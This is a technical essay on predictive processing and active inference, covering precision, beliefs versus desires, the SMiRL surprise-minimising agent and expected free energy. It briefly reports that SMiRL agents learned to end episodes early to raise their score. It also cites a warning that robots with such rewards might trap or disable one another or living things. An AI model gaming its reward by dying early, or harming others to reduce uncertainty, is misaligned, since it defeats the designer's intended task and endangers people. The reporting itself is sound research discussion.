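The dilemma matters less for a machine with a narrow job. A heater controller never has to act against its target, as a person does when fasting, and its designer can store the prediction of 20 °C where the learning algorithm can't change it. But then the designer has chosen the goal, and the rule of reducing error played no part in that choice.

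### Confidence in the prediction

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that resistance to evidence comes in degrees. What matters is precision, the confidence attached to a prediction. For a bell-shaped distribution, precision is one divided by the variance, and Bayesian updating takes an average weighted by precision. If a prediction $m$ has precision $\pi_m$ and the sensory evidence $y$ has precision $\pi_y$, the updated estimate is

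$$\mu=\frac{\pi_m m+\pi_y y}{\pi_m+\pi_y}.$$

Suppose someone is about to reach for a mug 30 cm away. They predict that their hand is at the mug, but they sense it at 0 cm. If the prediction is nine times as precise as the senses, they estimate that the hand is at 27 cm, and they can close the 27 cm gap between the estimate and the sensed position by moving the hand. If the senses are nine times as precise as the prediction, the estimate is 3 cm, which leaves a gap of only 3 cm for movement to correct.

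According to *The Many Roles of Precision in Action*, the hand moves because the motor cortex sends down predictions about the state of the muscles and joints, and reflexes in the spinal cord contract the muscles until the predictions are roughly true. Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013) explain in *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions* that these predictions must override the evidence that the body isn't moving yet, so the brain has to turn down the precision of that evidence. This is called sensory attenuation. A person who ignores these sensations will also miss ones that come from outside the body.

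This explains how a prediction could move a limb, but not why the prediction of drinking should be the precise one. Van de Cruys and colleagues list several sources of precision. Some predictions about the body are precise from birth. Others become precise through repetition, as habits do, or when children pick up the expectations of parents and friends. An agent also adopts a goal more readily when it does better than expected at reducing errors.

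No expectation has permanent priority. In a hunger striker, a social or ideological expectation is temporarily more precise than the predictions about the body. An agent can also revise an expectation instead of fulfilling it, as when a child who sees herself as brilliant at maths finds out that she isn't. Van de Cruys and colleagues conclude that direction of fit is "a constant negotiation", and that there is no essential difference between desires and beliefs.

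Precision handles Klein's examples better than fixed predictions do, because it needs no list of exceptions. But the explanation of the hunger strike is circular unless someone can measure the precision separately, because otherwise the only evidence that the political expectation is more precise is that the striker isn't eating. Van de Cruys and colleagues mention relevant experiments, in which researchers changed how confidently people expected pain relief from a placebo and the amount of relief changed too. Those experiments support a link between confidence and bodily responses, but they don't test what makes someone give up food. Junker and colleagues also warn against assuming that a person adjusts precision to suit the occasion. The adjustment would need its own motive, which would leave the theory with an unexplained agent inside the agent.

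Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) further object in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* that precision is zero-sum, so giving more weight to a prediction means giving less to the evidence. In the mug example, the prediction has a weight of 0.9 and the evidence 0.1, so the person who is ready to move is also wrong by 27 cm about where their hand is. Yet people can watch themselves reach and correct the movement if something disturbs it. Klein (2018) similarly argued in a note to *What do predictive coders want?* that if perception is the brain's best current prediction, people would have to hallucinate having reached their goal to move towards it. *Active inference and speech motor control* still treats this as a problem, because a single prediction can't represent both where a part of the body is and where it should go.

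Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the brain may not distinguish beliefs from desires, but they object to the claim that no level distinguishes them. They give two clinical examples. People with drug addictions can expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel compelled to take it, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel strong urges to do things that they believe have no effect.

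In *Born to act*, Krupnik (2025) defends the single-state view by arguing that living things act by default. Bacteria, for example, respond to chemicals without any desire. For Krupnik, the question is how more complex animals hold back, as a honeybee does when it watches another bee's dance to the end before flying off to forage. Krupnik suggests that an action is delayed until the brain gives less weight to the evidence that the body is still. This is a plausible account of when an action happens, but it doesn't explain whether the action happens at all. Krupnik explains that through feelings, which regulate the precision of plans, and calls the whole process "desire". This may be a good theory of what desires are, but it doesn't seem to do without them.

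### Expecting an outcome and trying to prevent it

Van de Cruys and colleagues emphasise optimistic predictions, which they also use to explain why an agent would leave a dark room. Sun and Firestone (2020) ask about pessimistic ones in a second paper, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*. Someone going out for the evening predicts, from experience, that they will drink too much, so they take less cash and ask their friends to keep an eye on them. But if predictions lead people to fulfil them, this one should make the person drink more, and the friends, who now expect it too, should encourage the drinking.

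If the person gives drinking too much a probability of 0.7, then drinking too much has a surprise of 0.51 bits and drinking moderately has a surprise of 1.74 bits. An agent that acts to fulfil its forecast should therefore drink too much. Precision doesn't help, because it measures confidence in a forecast rather than determination to bring something about, and the person may be much more confident that they will drink too much than that they won't, even though they are determined not to.

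Sun and Firestone consider two replies. The first is that people may not know what they really predict, so the drinker may expect a sober evening without realising it. The second is that the real prediction may be "I'll drink too much, or I'll do something to prevent it". They think the first reply requires people to be implausibly ignorant of their own minds, and the second doesn't make clear what selects between the alternatives. Neither reply seems to cover people who expect a stock-market crash but do nothing to cause one, or who expect their candidate to lose but don't campaign for the opponent.

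They also argue that the word "optimistic" brings desires back in. An optimistic prediction is roughly a prediction that you will get what you want, and what counts as optimistic depends on the person. An ascetic might look forward to a day of solitary meditation, while most people would prefer a feast with friends. Evolution can't determine what counts as optimistic, since the ascetic isn't doing what evolution would favour.

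Steven Byrnes makes the general point in a section he added to *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* in December 2024: a person can want something without expecting it, or expect it without wanting it. Someone who applies for a job alongside a thousand others wants the job but doesn't expect to get it, while the drinker expects something he doesn't want. Byrnes considers this distinction obvious, but he hasn't found a discussion of it in the active inference literature that makes sense to him.

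Christopher King replies in *The Way You Go Depends A Good Deal On Where You Want To Get* that a prediction like "I will be warm", made by the person who then goes indoors, is well calibrated because the agent will act on it. In this method, called planning as inference, the agent assumes it will soon be comfortable, works out which present action is most probable given that assumption, and takes that action.

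King also explains why some errors lead an agent to revise its beliefs instead of acting. Actions can only affect the future, so an agent has to revise its beliefs about the past. While eating, King once believed there was still food to chew after swallowing it all. King bit on nothing because of this false belief, but did not put more food in to make it true.

This answers the complaint that goal-predictions must be false, but not the pessimism objection, because an unwanted prediction can fulfil itself just as well. Suppose the drinker has a 0.3 chance of moderation with a full wallet and a 0.8 chance with little cash, and is initially equally likely to take either. If they assume they will be moderate, the probability that they took little cash is 0.73, so they leave the money at home and are probably moderate. If they assume they will drink too much, the probability that they took a full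 wallet is 0.78, so they take the money and probably drink too much. Whichever prediction the drinker starts from will probably come true, so they can't use calibration to choose between them.

Timing doesn't separate the cases either, because the crash and the lost election are in the future, and people who foresee them still don't try to bring them about. The job applicant also needs more than the assumption of success. Assuming success may be a sensible way to choose what to write in the application, but the applicant's chance of getting the job may still be one in a thousand, and they need that number to decide whether to apply elsewhere.

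### Separate forecasts and preferences

An agent can keep its forecast separate from its prior preferences. Junker and colleagues trace this design to models that Friston and others introduced in 2015, which score plans by their likely future outcomes. The standard versions use three tables. Table A gives the probability of each observation in each state of the world, table B gives the probability of moving from one state to another under each plan, and table C lists the preferred outcomes. The agent updates A and B as it learns, but most models have no rule for updating C.

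Junker and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that prefers to see red but has only ever found blue. Suppose it now forecasts blue with probability 0.99, while its preferences give red 0.9 and blue 0.1. Another blue observation has a surprise of only 0.01 bits under the forecast, because the agent's beliefs are accurate, but 3.32 bits under the preferences, because it isn't getting what it prefers. Learning doesn't change the preferences in C, so more of it can't reduce the second number. This solves the original puzzle of the thirsty agent, which can learn that it is not drinking but can't remove the mismatch with its preferences that way.

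Separating preferences from forecasts also solves the problem of the drinker. If the agent's preferences assign a probability of 0.95 to moderation and 0.05 to drinking too much, the expected surprise is 3.05 bits with a full wallet and 0.92 bits with little cash, so the agent takes little cash. Its forecast can be as pessimistic as the evidence requires, because the forecast is not a goal. In Klein's case of the unsafe water, the news changes the forecast of what will happen after a drink, and the agent avoids the water because it already prefers not to be ill.

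Junker and colleagues think this restores the division between belief and desire. The preferred outcomes function as desires because they guide the choice of plans, the agent tries to make the world fit them, and they do not change when its beliefs about the world do. The resulting theory resembles reinforcement learning, which also represents probabilities and values separately.

Some proponents of these models call prior preferences beliefs, but this doesn't change what the preferences do, because they are utilities in another form. *Hierarchical Active Inference*, for example, equates the value of an outcome with the logarithm of its prior probability, and concludes that no separate representation of value is necessary because prior beliefs already include it. In this literature, "belief" can mean any probability distribution, whatever the agent uses it for.

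Other proponents keep desires in the theory. In *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) respond to the worry that the mathematics has no term for desires, and according to Junker and colleagues they find terms that play that role. This seems the better position. It gives up the claim that a single kind of state explains all behaviour, which matters to a theory of the mind but which the designer of an artificial agent doesn't need. Torresan and colleagues' grid agents already worked this way, since they had to learn what their moves did while the designers set the preferences.

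Another reason Byrnes separates forecasting from acting is that they are different learning problems. An agent that forecasts 18 °C and then reads 15 °C knows that its forecast was 3 degrees too high, and can correct whatever in its model produced the error. If it looks for water in the left-hand cupboard and finds none, it learns that the choice failed but not what it should have done instead. The agent can therefore learn to forecast from the error in each answer, but it needs something like reinforcement learning to learn how to act.

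Roman Leventov, in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, accepts that the two algorithms are usually separate but thinks studying them as one system is still useful. He compares them to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network is trained to produce fake data and another to detect it. Leventov is right that nobody could understand such a system by looking at only one of the networks. But the example also supports Byrnes, because the two networks have opposite objectives and the system works only because training updates them differently.

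Planning narrows the gap somewhat, because an agent with a good model of the kitchen can compare the cupboards without opening them. But it still has to learn that model from its prediction errors and then use its preferences to choose between them.

In the comments on *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Byrnes connects this to wishful thinking. People don't keep opening their wallets expecting to find a huge wad of cash, even though they would like to find one. He thinks the brain mostly avoids wishful thinking because it updates its model of the world using sensory prediction errors, not rewards, and that merging desires with beliefs makes it worse. A defender of the theory replied that its proponents are less interested in designing better agents than in how mind arises from matter. That may be a good reason to study free energy, but it doesn't rebut Byrnes's advice to designers.

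Separate tables are not enough if the agent updates them in the same way. Junker and colleagues discuss simulations by Sajid and others (2021) in which an agent learned its preferences by Bayesian updating, so it came to prefer whatever it observed most often. When it ran into obstacles more often than it reached the goal, it learned to seek out the obstacles.

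## Learning what to expect from experience

The agent that came to seek out obstacles did so because its preferences followed its experience. Surprise minimising reinforcement learning (SMiRL) is designed to work this way. It learns its reference distribution from experience, as the heater controller did by counting its own readings, and has no table of preferred outcomes. Berseth and colleagues published the method in 2019 and revised it until 2021, and researchers who propose other surprise-based drives still use it as a baseline.

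### One step of the algorithm

At time $t$ the agent has a record of every state in the episode so far. It fits a probability model $p_{\theta_t}$ to that record, where $\theta_t$ stands for the model's parameters. The policy chooses an action, which leads to a new state $s_{t+1}$, and the agent receives the reward

$$r_t=\log p_{\theta_t}(s_{t+1}),$$

which is the new state's surprise with the sign reversed. The agent then adds the state to the record, refits the model and chooses again. When the episode ends, it throws the record away, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Berseth and colleagues think of each episode as a lifetime. The policy carries over from one lifetime to the next but the record doesn't, so a well-trained agent starts out knowing how to make its surroundings predictable, although nothing around it is familiar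 yet.

In Tetris, for example, they used a board four squares wide and ten high. The model gives each square $i$ its own probability $\theta_i$ of being filled, equal to the fraction of earlier frames in which it was. With $s_i=1$ for a filled square and $s_i=0$ for an empty one, the reward is

$$\log p_\theta(s)=\sum_i\big[s_i\log\theta_i+(1-s_i)\log(1-\theta_i)\big].$$

In Tetris, a square that has been empty in nine frames out of ten adds 0.11 nats of surprise if it is empty again and 2.30 nats if it is filled. *Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos* (Berseth, 2020) shows how, as the game goes on, the model comes to assign a higher probability to filled squares in the bottom row than elsewhere. A tall stack is then surprising, and the agent can prevent one only by completing rows, which removes them from the board.

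The same board can earn a bad score early in an episode and a good one fifty moves later. This difference would look like noise to a policy that received only the board. SMiRL's policy therefore also receives the model's parameters and the step number, which determines how fast the model will change. If a square has been filled in half the frames so far, one more filled frame raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.67 after two frames, but only to 0.505 after a hundred. The state, the parameters and the step number together contain everything relevant to future rewards, so ordinary reinforcement-learning methods apply.

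The form of the model also matters. The Tetris model treats the squares as independent, so it can't represent patterns among them. Suppose an agent alternated between one board and its exact negative. A model of whole boards would soon assign each a surprise of about 0.69 nats, but the square-by-square model would give every square a 0.5 probability of being filled, which makes the surprise of any board 27.7 nats. For images, Berseth and colleagues also tried a neural network that compresses each frame into a few numbers, and fitted the episode's model to those numbers. The network keeps learning between episodes, so the reward is no longer a fixed function of what the policy receives, but the agents often learned faster anyway.

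### Why shelter pays in the long run

According to Berseth, a SMiRL agent can raise its reward by visiting familiar states, or states that will make later ones more familiar. The standard example is an agent that builds a house in changeable weather. Building exposes it to unfamiliar states, but once it is inside, the weather no longer affects what it observes.

A small calculation shows when this is worthwhile. Suppose there are four equally likely kinds of weather and a fifth state, being indoors, which the agent hasn't yet experienced in this episode. The agent estimates probabilities by adding one to each state's count. After it has seen each kind of weather twice, the adjusted counts total 13, so each kind has an estimated probability of 3/13 and being indoors has 1/13. One more step outside scores $\ln(3/13)=-1.47$ and the first step indoors scores $\ln(1/13)=-2.56$, so an agent that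 considered only the next step would never go in.

| Step | Score indoors | Average score outdoors | Running total, indoors minus outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.56 | −1.47 | −1.10 |
| 2 | −1.95 | −1.47 | −1.58 |
| 3 | −1.61 | −1.47 | −1.72 |
| 4 | −1.39 | −1.47 | −1.63 |
| 6 | −1.10 | −1.47 | −1.02 |
| 8 | −0.92 | −1.47 | 0.00 |
| 10 | −0.79 | −1.46 | +1.30 |

From the fourth step onwards, being indoors scores better than being outdoors, and by the eighth step the agent has made up the points it lost at first. If fewer than eight steps remain, it should stay out in the rain. The policy needs the counts and the step number to make this choice, because being indoors could score −2.56 or −0.92. The agent can learn from earlier lifetimes that going indoors eventually raises its total score.

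If the agent waits until it has seen each kind of weather ten times, its first step indoors scores −3.81, and it needs about forty steps to make up for that. A SMiRL agent therefore becomes more conservative as it gains experience, even if the shelter is as good as before.

### What a high score guarantees

The formal justification for the reward is a bound on entropy. Average surprise is never smaller than entropy, and applying this at every step of an episode gives

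$$\sum_t H(s_t)\;\le\;\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the negative of the expected total reward. Raising the reward therefore lowers an upper bound on the total entropy of the agent's states, which is what Berseth and colleagues mean by preserving order amid chaos.

The inequality holds for a model that stays the same from one episode to the next, but it can fail for SMiRL, which fits a new model in each episode. Suppose an agent starts in one of four rooms at random and never leaves it. Across many episodes, its location at any given step has an entropy of 1.39 nats, which adds up to 139 nats over 100 steps. With add-one counts, however, the agent soon learns which room it is in, so its total surprise in an episode is only 12 nats, far below the entropy it was supposed to bound from above.

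The score bounds the entropy of each state given the episode so far. A high score therefore means that once an episode is under way, the agent's next state is fairly predictable, though the agent may still end up in different states in different episodes.

### The incentive to die early

With a finite list of possible states, the log of a probability is never positive, so an extra step can never raise the total. At a steady −3 per step, an agent that dies at step 20 finishes with −60, while one that survives for 100 steps finishes with −300, so the agent that dies earlier gets the higher total.

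Berseth and colleagues report in their appendix that agents did learn to end episodes early, so the researchers fixed the episode length. They trained the Doom agents in "god mode", which makes the player invincible. In Tetris, a stack that reaches the top resets the board, but the episode and its record continue. The only penalty for dying is then the surprise of the states before and after it.

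For continuous quantities such as joint angles, the model uses a bell curve in each dimension, and the height of a bell curve can exceed 1. A steady agent can then have a positive score, which would favour long episodes. Measuring a position in millimetres instead of metres lowers every score by $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats. This makes no difference when the episode length is fixed, because the shift is the same for all policies. But if the agent can end the episode, a change of units could determine whether it scores higher by continuing or by stopping.

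A designer could also add a constant to each step's score, large enough to make survival worthwhile, but that is an explicit reward for staying alive. Even though SMiRL needs no score for the task, the designer still has to decide what happens when the agent dies.

### What the agents learned

The experiments, from 2019 to 2021, trained policies from scratch on small simulated tasks. Berseth and colleagues compared SMiRL with two curiosity methods. ICM rewards an agent for errors in predicting the results of its actions, and RND rewards it for reaching states on which a neural network has had little training. They also trained an "oracle" agent on the task's own reward to show what was achievable. In the preprint, they trained each method with five random seeds in Tetris and Doom, and three in the humanoid tasks.

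The Tetris game used pieces of three squares and lasted up to 100 moves. After 2,000 rounds of training, the SMiRL agent played almost perfectly, with no deaths, and did about as well as the oracle. The curiosity agents built increasingly varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing them, and their play got worse.

In the Doom task TakeCover, enemies throw fireballs at the agent, which can only move left or right. The SMiRL agent learned to dodge them almost as well as the oracle, because an explosion fills the screen with unusual pixels.

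The humanoid is a simulated two-dimensional figure. In one task it starts at the edge of a cliff, moving forward at 1 metre per second. In another it stands on a treadmill that carries it backwards at the same speed. In a third it balances on a narrow pedestal while the simulator pushes it and throws boxes at it. In all three tasks, SMiRL reduced the share of episodes in which the figure fell. SMiRL agents braced against the ground at the cliff edge and hopped forward on the treadmill, whereas novelty-seeking agents jumped off the cliff and rolled around on the treadmill.

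SMiRL alone had trouble finding a proper walking gait because its reward doesn't encourage trying new movements. Adding ICM's curiosity reward gave a better gait and kept the figure on the treadmill longer. The two rewards are compatible because they use different models, so a movement can have consequences the agent hasn't learned to predict and still lead to a familiar posture.

HauntedHouse tests whether an agent will accept more surprise now to have less later, as in the shelter example. Enemies chase the agent, which can observe only its immediate surroundings, and a safe room lies beyond doors that change position every episode. The trained agent searched for the doors, and its surprise was higher early in the episode and much lower once it was safe.

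The researchers could also influence the agent by adding states to the record before an episode began. When they added a picture of a box or a checkerboard before a Tetris episode, the agent arranged its blocks to resemble it. The added states fix part of the reference distribution, which is otherwise learned, and their effect depends on how many the designer adds. One picture makes up a tenth of the record after nine moves. For a walking task, the researchers added eight example walks of 256 steps each, which would still make up eight-ninths of the record after another 256 steps.

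In that task and in a second Doom task, DefendTheLine, they added SMiRL's reward to the ordinary one, weighted so that the two were similar in size. The walking figure fell less often during training and earned more of the task reward, and the examples reduced falls further. In DefendTheLine, where the agent has to survive by shooting approaching enemies, it learned faster with the combined reward than with the task reward alone or the task reward plus a curiosity bonus. These results are good evidence for minimising surprise as a safety aid in tasks where most unusual events are accidents. They are weaker evidence for it as a sole motive, because the designers chose tasks in which failing looks unlike succeeding.

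### Later tests and extensions

*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, including Berseth, 2024) repeated the Tetris experiment with five seeds and games of up to 200 moves. The surprise minimiser learned to survive to the end, and surprise was a better training signal than the game's own reward. According to the appendix, that reward was 0 at every step and −100 for losing, so the comparison favours any score that gives feedback after each piece.

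They also built a game in which an agent can catch randomly moving butterflies. The agent observes a map with a separate layer for each type of object. On a large map, the surprise minimiser learned to catch butterflies without a reward for doing so, because a caught butterfly no longer changes its layer. In a maze where nothing else moved, it stood still.

In 2026, Furutanpey and Dustdar ran SMiRL on small versions of both games with 15 seeds. It caught 2.71 butterflies per episode, compared with 2.29 for an agent that moved at random and 4.11 for one trained on the task reward. It rarely found the exit of the maze. The weak butterfly result may only show that SMiRL learns slowly, since Furutanpey and Dustdar trained for 250,000 steps and Hugessen and colleagues for ten million. Furutanpey and Dustdar's own method replaces SMiRL's reward. It rewards what the agent can still learn about its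 environment and penalises the randomness that remains, so the agent avoids surprise only once it has little left to learn. This agent caught 3.47 butterflies per episode and, at its best, reached the exit in 79% of recent episodes.

In *Of Mice and Machines*, Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025) tried to use surprise to make an agent as cautious as a mouse. Real mice crossed an arena to reach water while a robot chased them and blew air at them. A simulated agent faced the same task, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a puff of air. The mice paused near the entrance in 27.7% of trials, but the agent never did. Adding a SMiRL-style surprise penalty did not make it pause. Han and colleagues say this is because the penalty applies to all surprises alike, so it also discourages a sudden move from danger to safety.

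That explanation is plausible, but their experiment didn't test SMiRL's reward. Estimating how familiar each state was proved too demanding, so they penalised errors in predicting the next state instead. The two measures can differ, since an agent may correctly predict what it will find in a corner it has never visited, even though that corner is unfamiliar. (The printed formula also has the wrong sign and would reward unlikely states, but this is probably a slip because the text describes a penalty.) The agent did learn to wait in 32.4% of trials when Han and colleagues amplified its memories of being caught and penalised situations in which the predicted value of different actions varied widely.

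### How the choice of observations sets the goal

The main trap in applying SMiRL is that a designer who chooses what the agent observes also decides what it will try to keep steady. If the butterfly map had no layer for butterflies, catching them would not affect the score. The humanoid's state consists of joint angles and the velocities of its body parts, so its position on the treadmill has no direct effect on its reward. It stays on because falling off makes its limbs move in unusual ways. Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of state representation strongly influences behaviour, and suggest using it to specify tasks without designing a reward. But a goal set this way is easier to overlook than one written as a reward function, because a list of sensors looks like a technical detail.

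*Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) showed that SMiRL can work badly when the agent observes only part of its environment. One simulated world had an empty room and a busy room with moving particles, which the agent could freeze when close enough to see them. An agent that saw the whole world would have a reason to freeze the particles. But when SMiRL's reward was applied only to a small area around the agent, it often hid in the empty room and left the particles moving. SMiRL agents also tended to look away from the moving objects in two three-dimensional worlds, one with a bouncing box and the other with Doom monsters. Each method had three training runs and 150 test episodes per world.

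Rhinehart and colleagues address this by scoring the agent's beliefs about the whole world instead of its observations. Suppose an unseen particle is equally likely to be in any of four squares. An agent facing a blank wall sees almost nothing surprising, but its belief about the particle has an entropy of 1.39 nats. It can reduce this to zero by finding the particle and freezing it. The agent must first know that particles exist, so a separate exploration policy collects experience to train the model that produces these beliefs. The researchers compared several scores based on these beliefs.

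| What the score measures | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|
| Surprise of observations (SMiRL) | Hides from moving objects |
| Information gained about the hidden state | Finds moving objects and watches them without stopping them |
| Surprise of current beliefs, compared with earlier ones | In Doom, shoots the visible monsters, then looks back and forth over the cleared area |
| KL divergence of current beliefs from the average of earlier ones | Finds moving objects and stops them |

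The score in the last row, the researchers' main method, was among the most successful, but its formula doesn't fully explain why. An agent that hides and remains equally ignorant throughout the episode has beliefs that never differ from their average, so its divergence is zero, the best possible value. Scoring beliefs therefore doesn't necessarily rule out hiding. In the experiments the agents looked for the objects anyway, so the result probably depends on details of the learned beliefs and the training.

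Even with the right observations, an agent can find a bad state just as familiar as a good one would have been, as the heater controller did in its cold room. Familiarity can even favour the worse state. Suppose a robot has spent 100 steps with a jammed joint, and its model distinguishes only "jammed" from "working". With add-one counts, another jammed step has a surprise of 0.01 nats, while the first step after a repair has a surprise of 4.62 nats. Shelter eventually reduced total surprise because the weather kept changing, but a jammed joint is steady, so later steps would never make up for the added surprise of a repair, however long the episode.

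Other agents and living things are also unpredictable. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that several robots with their kind of reward would probably learn to trap or disable one another. A robot might also learn to trap or destroy living things, unless it estimated that cooperating with them would leave it with less uncertainty.

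## How the agent plans against future surprise

A SMiRL agent learns by trial and error, over many training episodes, that going indoors lowers its total surprise. An active inference agent usually tries to work this out in advance by scoring each plan's predicted results against its prior preferences.

The agent can't measure the surprise of observations that haven't happened, so it has to average over those a plan might produce. The obvious average is expected surprise, which ranks plans exactly as expected utility does. Active inference instead uses expected free energy, which also scores a plan on how much the agent would learn from it. Proponents say this preference for learning follows from minimising surprise, so an agent built to avoid surprise would also be curious. Several researchers have checked the mathematics and found that the preference doesn't follow.

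### Scoring a plan

Ordinary free energy compares the agent's belief about the hidden state with its model, given an observation it already has. Scoring a plan $\pi$ takes two changes. (Active inference papers call such a sequence of actions a policy.) The agent averages over $q(o,s\mid\pi)$, the probability it gives to being in state $s$ and observing $o$ if it follows the plan. It also replaces its model with one that contains the prior preferences, $p^*(o)\,q(s\mid o,\pi)$. The result is the expected free energy,

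$$G(\pi)=\sum_{o,s}q(o,s\mid\pi)\big[\ln q(s\mid\pi)-\ln q(s\mid o,\pi)-\ln p^*(o)\big].$$

Here $q(s\mid\pi)$ is what the agent predicts about the state before it sees anything, and $q(s\mid o,\pi)$ is what it would believe after seeing $o$. The best plan is the one with the lowest $G$, and a plan with several steps gets the sum of their scores. Grouping the terms gives

$$G(\pi)=\underbrace{\sum_o q(o\mid\pi)\big[-\ln p^*(o)\big]}_{\text{expected surprise}}-\underbrace{\sum_o q(o\mid\pi)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,q(s\mid\pi)\big)}_{\text{information gain}},$$

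where $q(o\mid\pi)$ is the predicted probability of the observation. Expected surprise measures how badly the predicted observations fit the preferences. Information gain is the average Bayesian surprise, the amount by which the agent expects its beliefs to move. An agent that minimises $G$ therefore tries to lower its surprisal and raise its Bayesian surprise.

The other standard form comes from Bayes' rule, by which $q(s\mid o,\pi)/q(s\mid\pi)=p(o\mid s)/q(o\mid\pi)$, where $p(o\mid s)$ is the probability of the observation in a given state. Substituting this into $G$ gives

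$$G(\pi)=\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,p^*(o)\big)}_{\text{risk}}+\underbrace{\sum_s q(s\mid\pi)\,H[p(o\mid s)]}_{\text{ambiguity}}.$$

Risk is the mismatch that a KL-matching agent minimises, so an agent that minimises risk shares its preference for lotteries. Ambiguity is the entropy that observations would still have if the agent knew the state. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) gives the example of reducing ambiguity by switching on a light in a dark room, after which each state of the room produces a distinctive view. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues, 2024) compares the preference for unambiguous observations to looking for lost keys under a streetlight, where the searcher can at least tell whether the keys are there.

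The ambiguity term corrects a weakness of plain KL matching, which gives credit for any unpredictable outcome, including television static. Static lowers the risk term by making observations more varied, but it raises ambiguity by the same amount, because knowing the state of the television wouldn't help to predict the pixels. The agent therefore gets credit for unpredictability only when the outcome tells it something about the hidden state. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that also gives the agent credit for learning about its model, such as how reliable a signal is.

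### Reading a cue before choosing

Suppose an animal stands at a fork in a maze. One arm holds food, equally likely to be the left or the right, and the animal can't leave an arm once it has entered. A coloured light nearby shows which arm has the food. The animal's preferences are expressed as probabilities, 0.9 for food and 0.1 for no food. For now, only the final outcome counts towards expected surprise, so the trip to the light adds none of its own.

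Finding food has a surprise of 0.105 nats, and finding none has 2.303. An animal that guesses finds food half the time, so its surprise averages 1.204 nats, compared with 0.105 for an animal that has read the light and so always finds food.

| | Guess an arm | Read the light, then choose |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of food | 1/2 | 1 |
| Expected surprise | 1.204 nats | 0.105 nats |
| Information gain | 0.693 nats | 0.693 nats |
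| Expected free energy | 0.511 nats | −0.588 nats |

The animal gains the same information from both plans, because entering an arm also shows where the food is. But the light shows this before the animal has to choose an arm. The light's advantage of 1.10 nats therefore comes entirely from lower expected surprise, and the animal would prefer the light even if it placed no value on information.

A reward maximiser would also seek information, because a reward of $\ln p^*(o)$ is the same surprise with its sign reversed. The agent only has to plan over its own beliefs, foreseeing that it will know more after looking and will act on what it knows. Wei (2024) points out in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* that the best reward-maximising policy for a problem with hidden states already does this. A value function of *beliefs about* states can produce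 information-seeking, although Friston and colleagues are right that no value function of states can.

Wei also explains why the information term helps. The standard active inference agent compares fixed sequences of actions, predicting each one as if its beliefs would not change on the way. It might compare "wait, then go left" with "read the light, then go left". Both sequences specify the left arm in advance, so both have an expected surprise of 1.204 nats at the end, and reading the light seems useless. The 0.693 nats of information gain lead the agent to read the light anyway. It then plans again and picks the correct arm. Wei proves a bound on how much reward such an agent loses compared with the ideal planner, and shows that the information term helps to reduce this loss. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) similarly finds that the standard scheme maximises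 reward only one step ahead, while a recursive version that accounts for future changes in belief does so over any finite number of steps.

The information term is an imperfect substitute for that foresight, because it counts information the agent will never use. Suppose a different light shows the colour of a locked room, which is equally likely to be any of eight, so that reading the light gains $\ln 8=2.08$ nats. If the animal has time for only one light, reading about the room and then guessing an arm has an expected free energy of −1.57 nats, well below the −0.59 for reading about the food. The animal therefore chooses to learn the room's colour, and its guess misses the food half the time. A reward maximiser would not give up any reward to learn the colour. Wei notes more generally that this kind of agent can become distracted from its task.

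Da Costa and colleagues describe a maze in which the contrast with reward maximisation looks starker. One arm pays $1,000 per step and the other takes $1,000, and the agent has two moves and may leave an arm after trying it. Their reward maximiser makes its first move at random because every location has an expected reward of zero on that move, but it looks only one step ahead. A reward maximiser that planned both moves would never stay put on the first, because reading the cue first earns $1,000 for certain, and trying an arm first earns either $2,000 or nothing, which also averages $1,000. Da Costa and colleagues say their own agent prefers the cue because it avoids risk. However, they set the log preference for each location equal to its payoff (apart from a sign error), and an agent with those preferences that planned both moves would give the two plans the same expected free energy.

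### Accepting surprise now to have less later

A trip to the light can reduce total surprise even if it increases surprise at first. Suppose the preferences apply at every step, and the animal spends the first step at the light, where there is certainly no food. That step has a surprise of 2.303 nats, but each later step has only 0.105. An animal that guesses instead averages 1.204 nats per step from the start, since half the time it is stuck in the empty arm. After two steps, the totals are equal at 2.41 nats. After three, the total is 2.51 nats for the animal that read the light and an average of 3.61 for the one that guessed.

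So an agent that minimises surprise may deliberately choose the most surprising option available. This is consistent with its goal if the goal covers all the remaining steps together. With one step left, the animal should guess, but with three or more it should go to the light. In the example of the shelter in changeable weather, early surprise also reduced later surprise, but it did so through familiarity. Here the reference distribution never changes, and the agent gains knowledge instead. Proponents of active inference use this kind of long-term planning to explain why an agent would leave a dark room.

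The colour of the light is also surprising in another sense. Before looking, the animal gives each of the two colours a probability of 1/2, so either one has a surprise of 0.693 nats under its own forecast, while a blank wall has none. An animal that avoided observations it couldn't predict would look at the wall. This animal looks at the light only because its score uses its preferences, which give hunger a low probability, and ignores how predictable the colour is.

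### Whether curiosity follows from minimising surprise

The usual argument for expected free energy, $G$, starts from the premise that agents minimise free energy. An agent must therefore expect to keep doing so, or it wouldn't be that kind of agent. Since the future is uncertain, it must minimise the *expected* free energy when it plans. This argument assumes that $G$ is the right way to extend free energy into the future. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) notes that the usual formula for $G$ is not the expected value of a variational free energy, and that several surveys and tutorials adopt it as a definition without trying to justify it.

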